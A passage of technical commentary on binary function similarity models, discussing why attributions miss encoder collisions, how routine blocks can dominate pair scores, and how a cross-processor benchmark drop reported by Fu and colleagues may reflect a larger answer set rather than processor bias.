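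The term describes the failure but not its cause in a particular pair. Both functions may contain the same routine blocks, such as error-handling code. A pairwise attribution would then give these blocks most of the score, and removing them from both functions should lower the score sharply. Alternatively, the encoder may discard the differences between the functions. For example, if it averages over all blocks, a graph made of two separate copies of a function gets the same embedding as one copy.

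Attributions are much less helpful in the second case. They divide up the score the model computed, so they can't highlight a difference the embedding doesn't capture. The pair scores for the doubled function would look like an ordinary good match, spread over twice as many blocks. To detect this kind of collision, one has to change something that should matter, such as the number of blocks or the order of the jumps, and check whether the embedding changes.

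The two causes also need different fixes. If routine blocks dominate the score, filtering them out or giving them less weight may be enough, but if the encoder loses information, the model itself has to change. Fu and colleagues suggest combining several embeddings or aligning the two graphs, which could preserve differences that a single embedding loses.

Benchmark results alone can also suggest the wrong cause. When Fu and colleagues searched across three processor types instead of one, the share of correct matches that Gemini-skip returned in its top five results fell from 62% to 25%. Much of this drop comes from the longer list of correct answers. Each function had up to 12 compiled versions instead of 4, and five results can include at most 5 of 12, or 42%. The share of the top five results that were correct fell only from 45% to 42%. Fu and colleagues conclude from the drop that the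 systems tend to favour functions compiled for the same type of processor. A better test of this hypothesis would use the same number of correct versions for each processor type and count how often the system ranks those for the query's own processor first.
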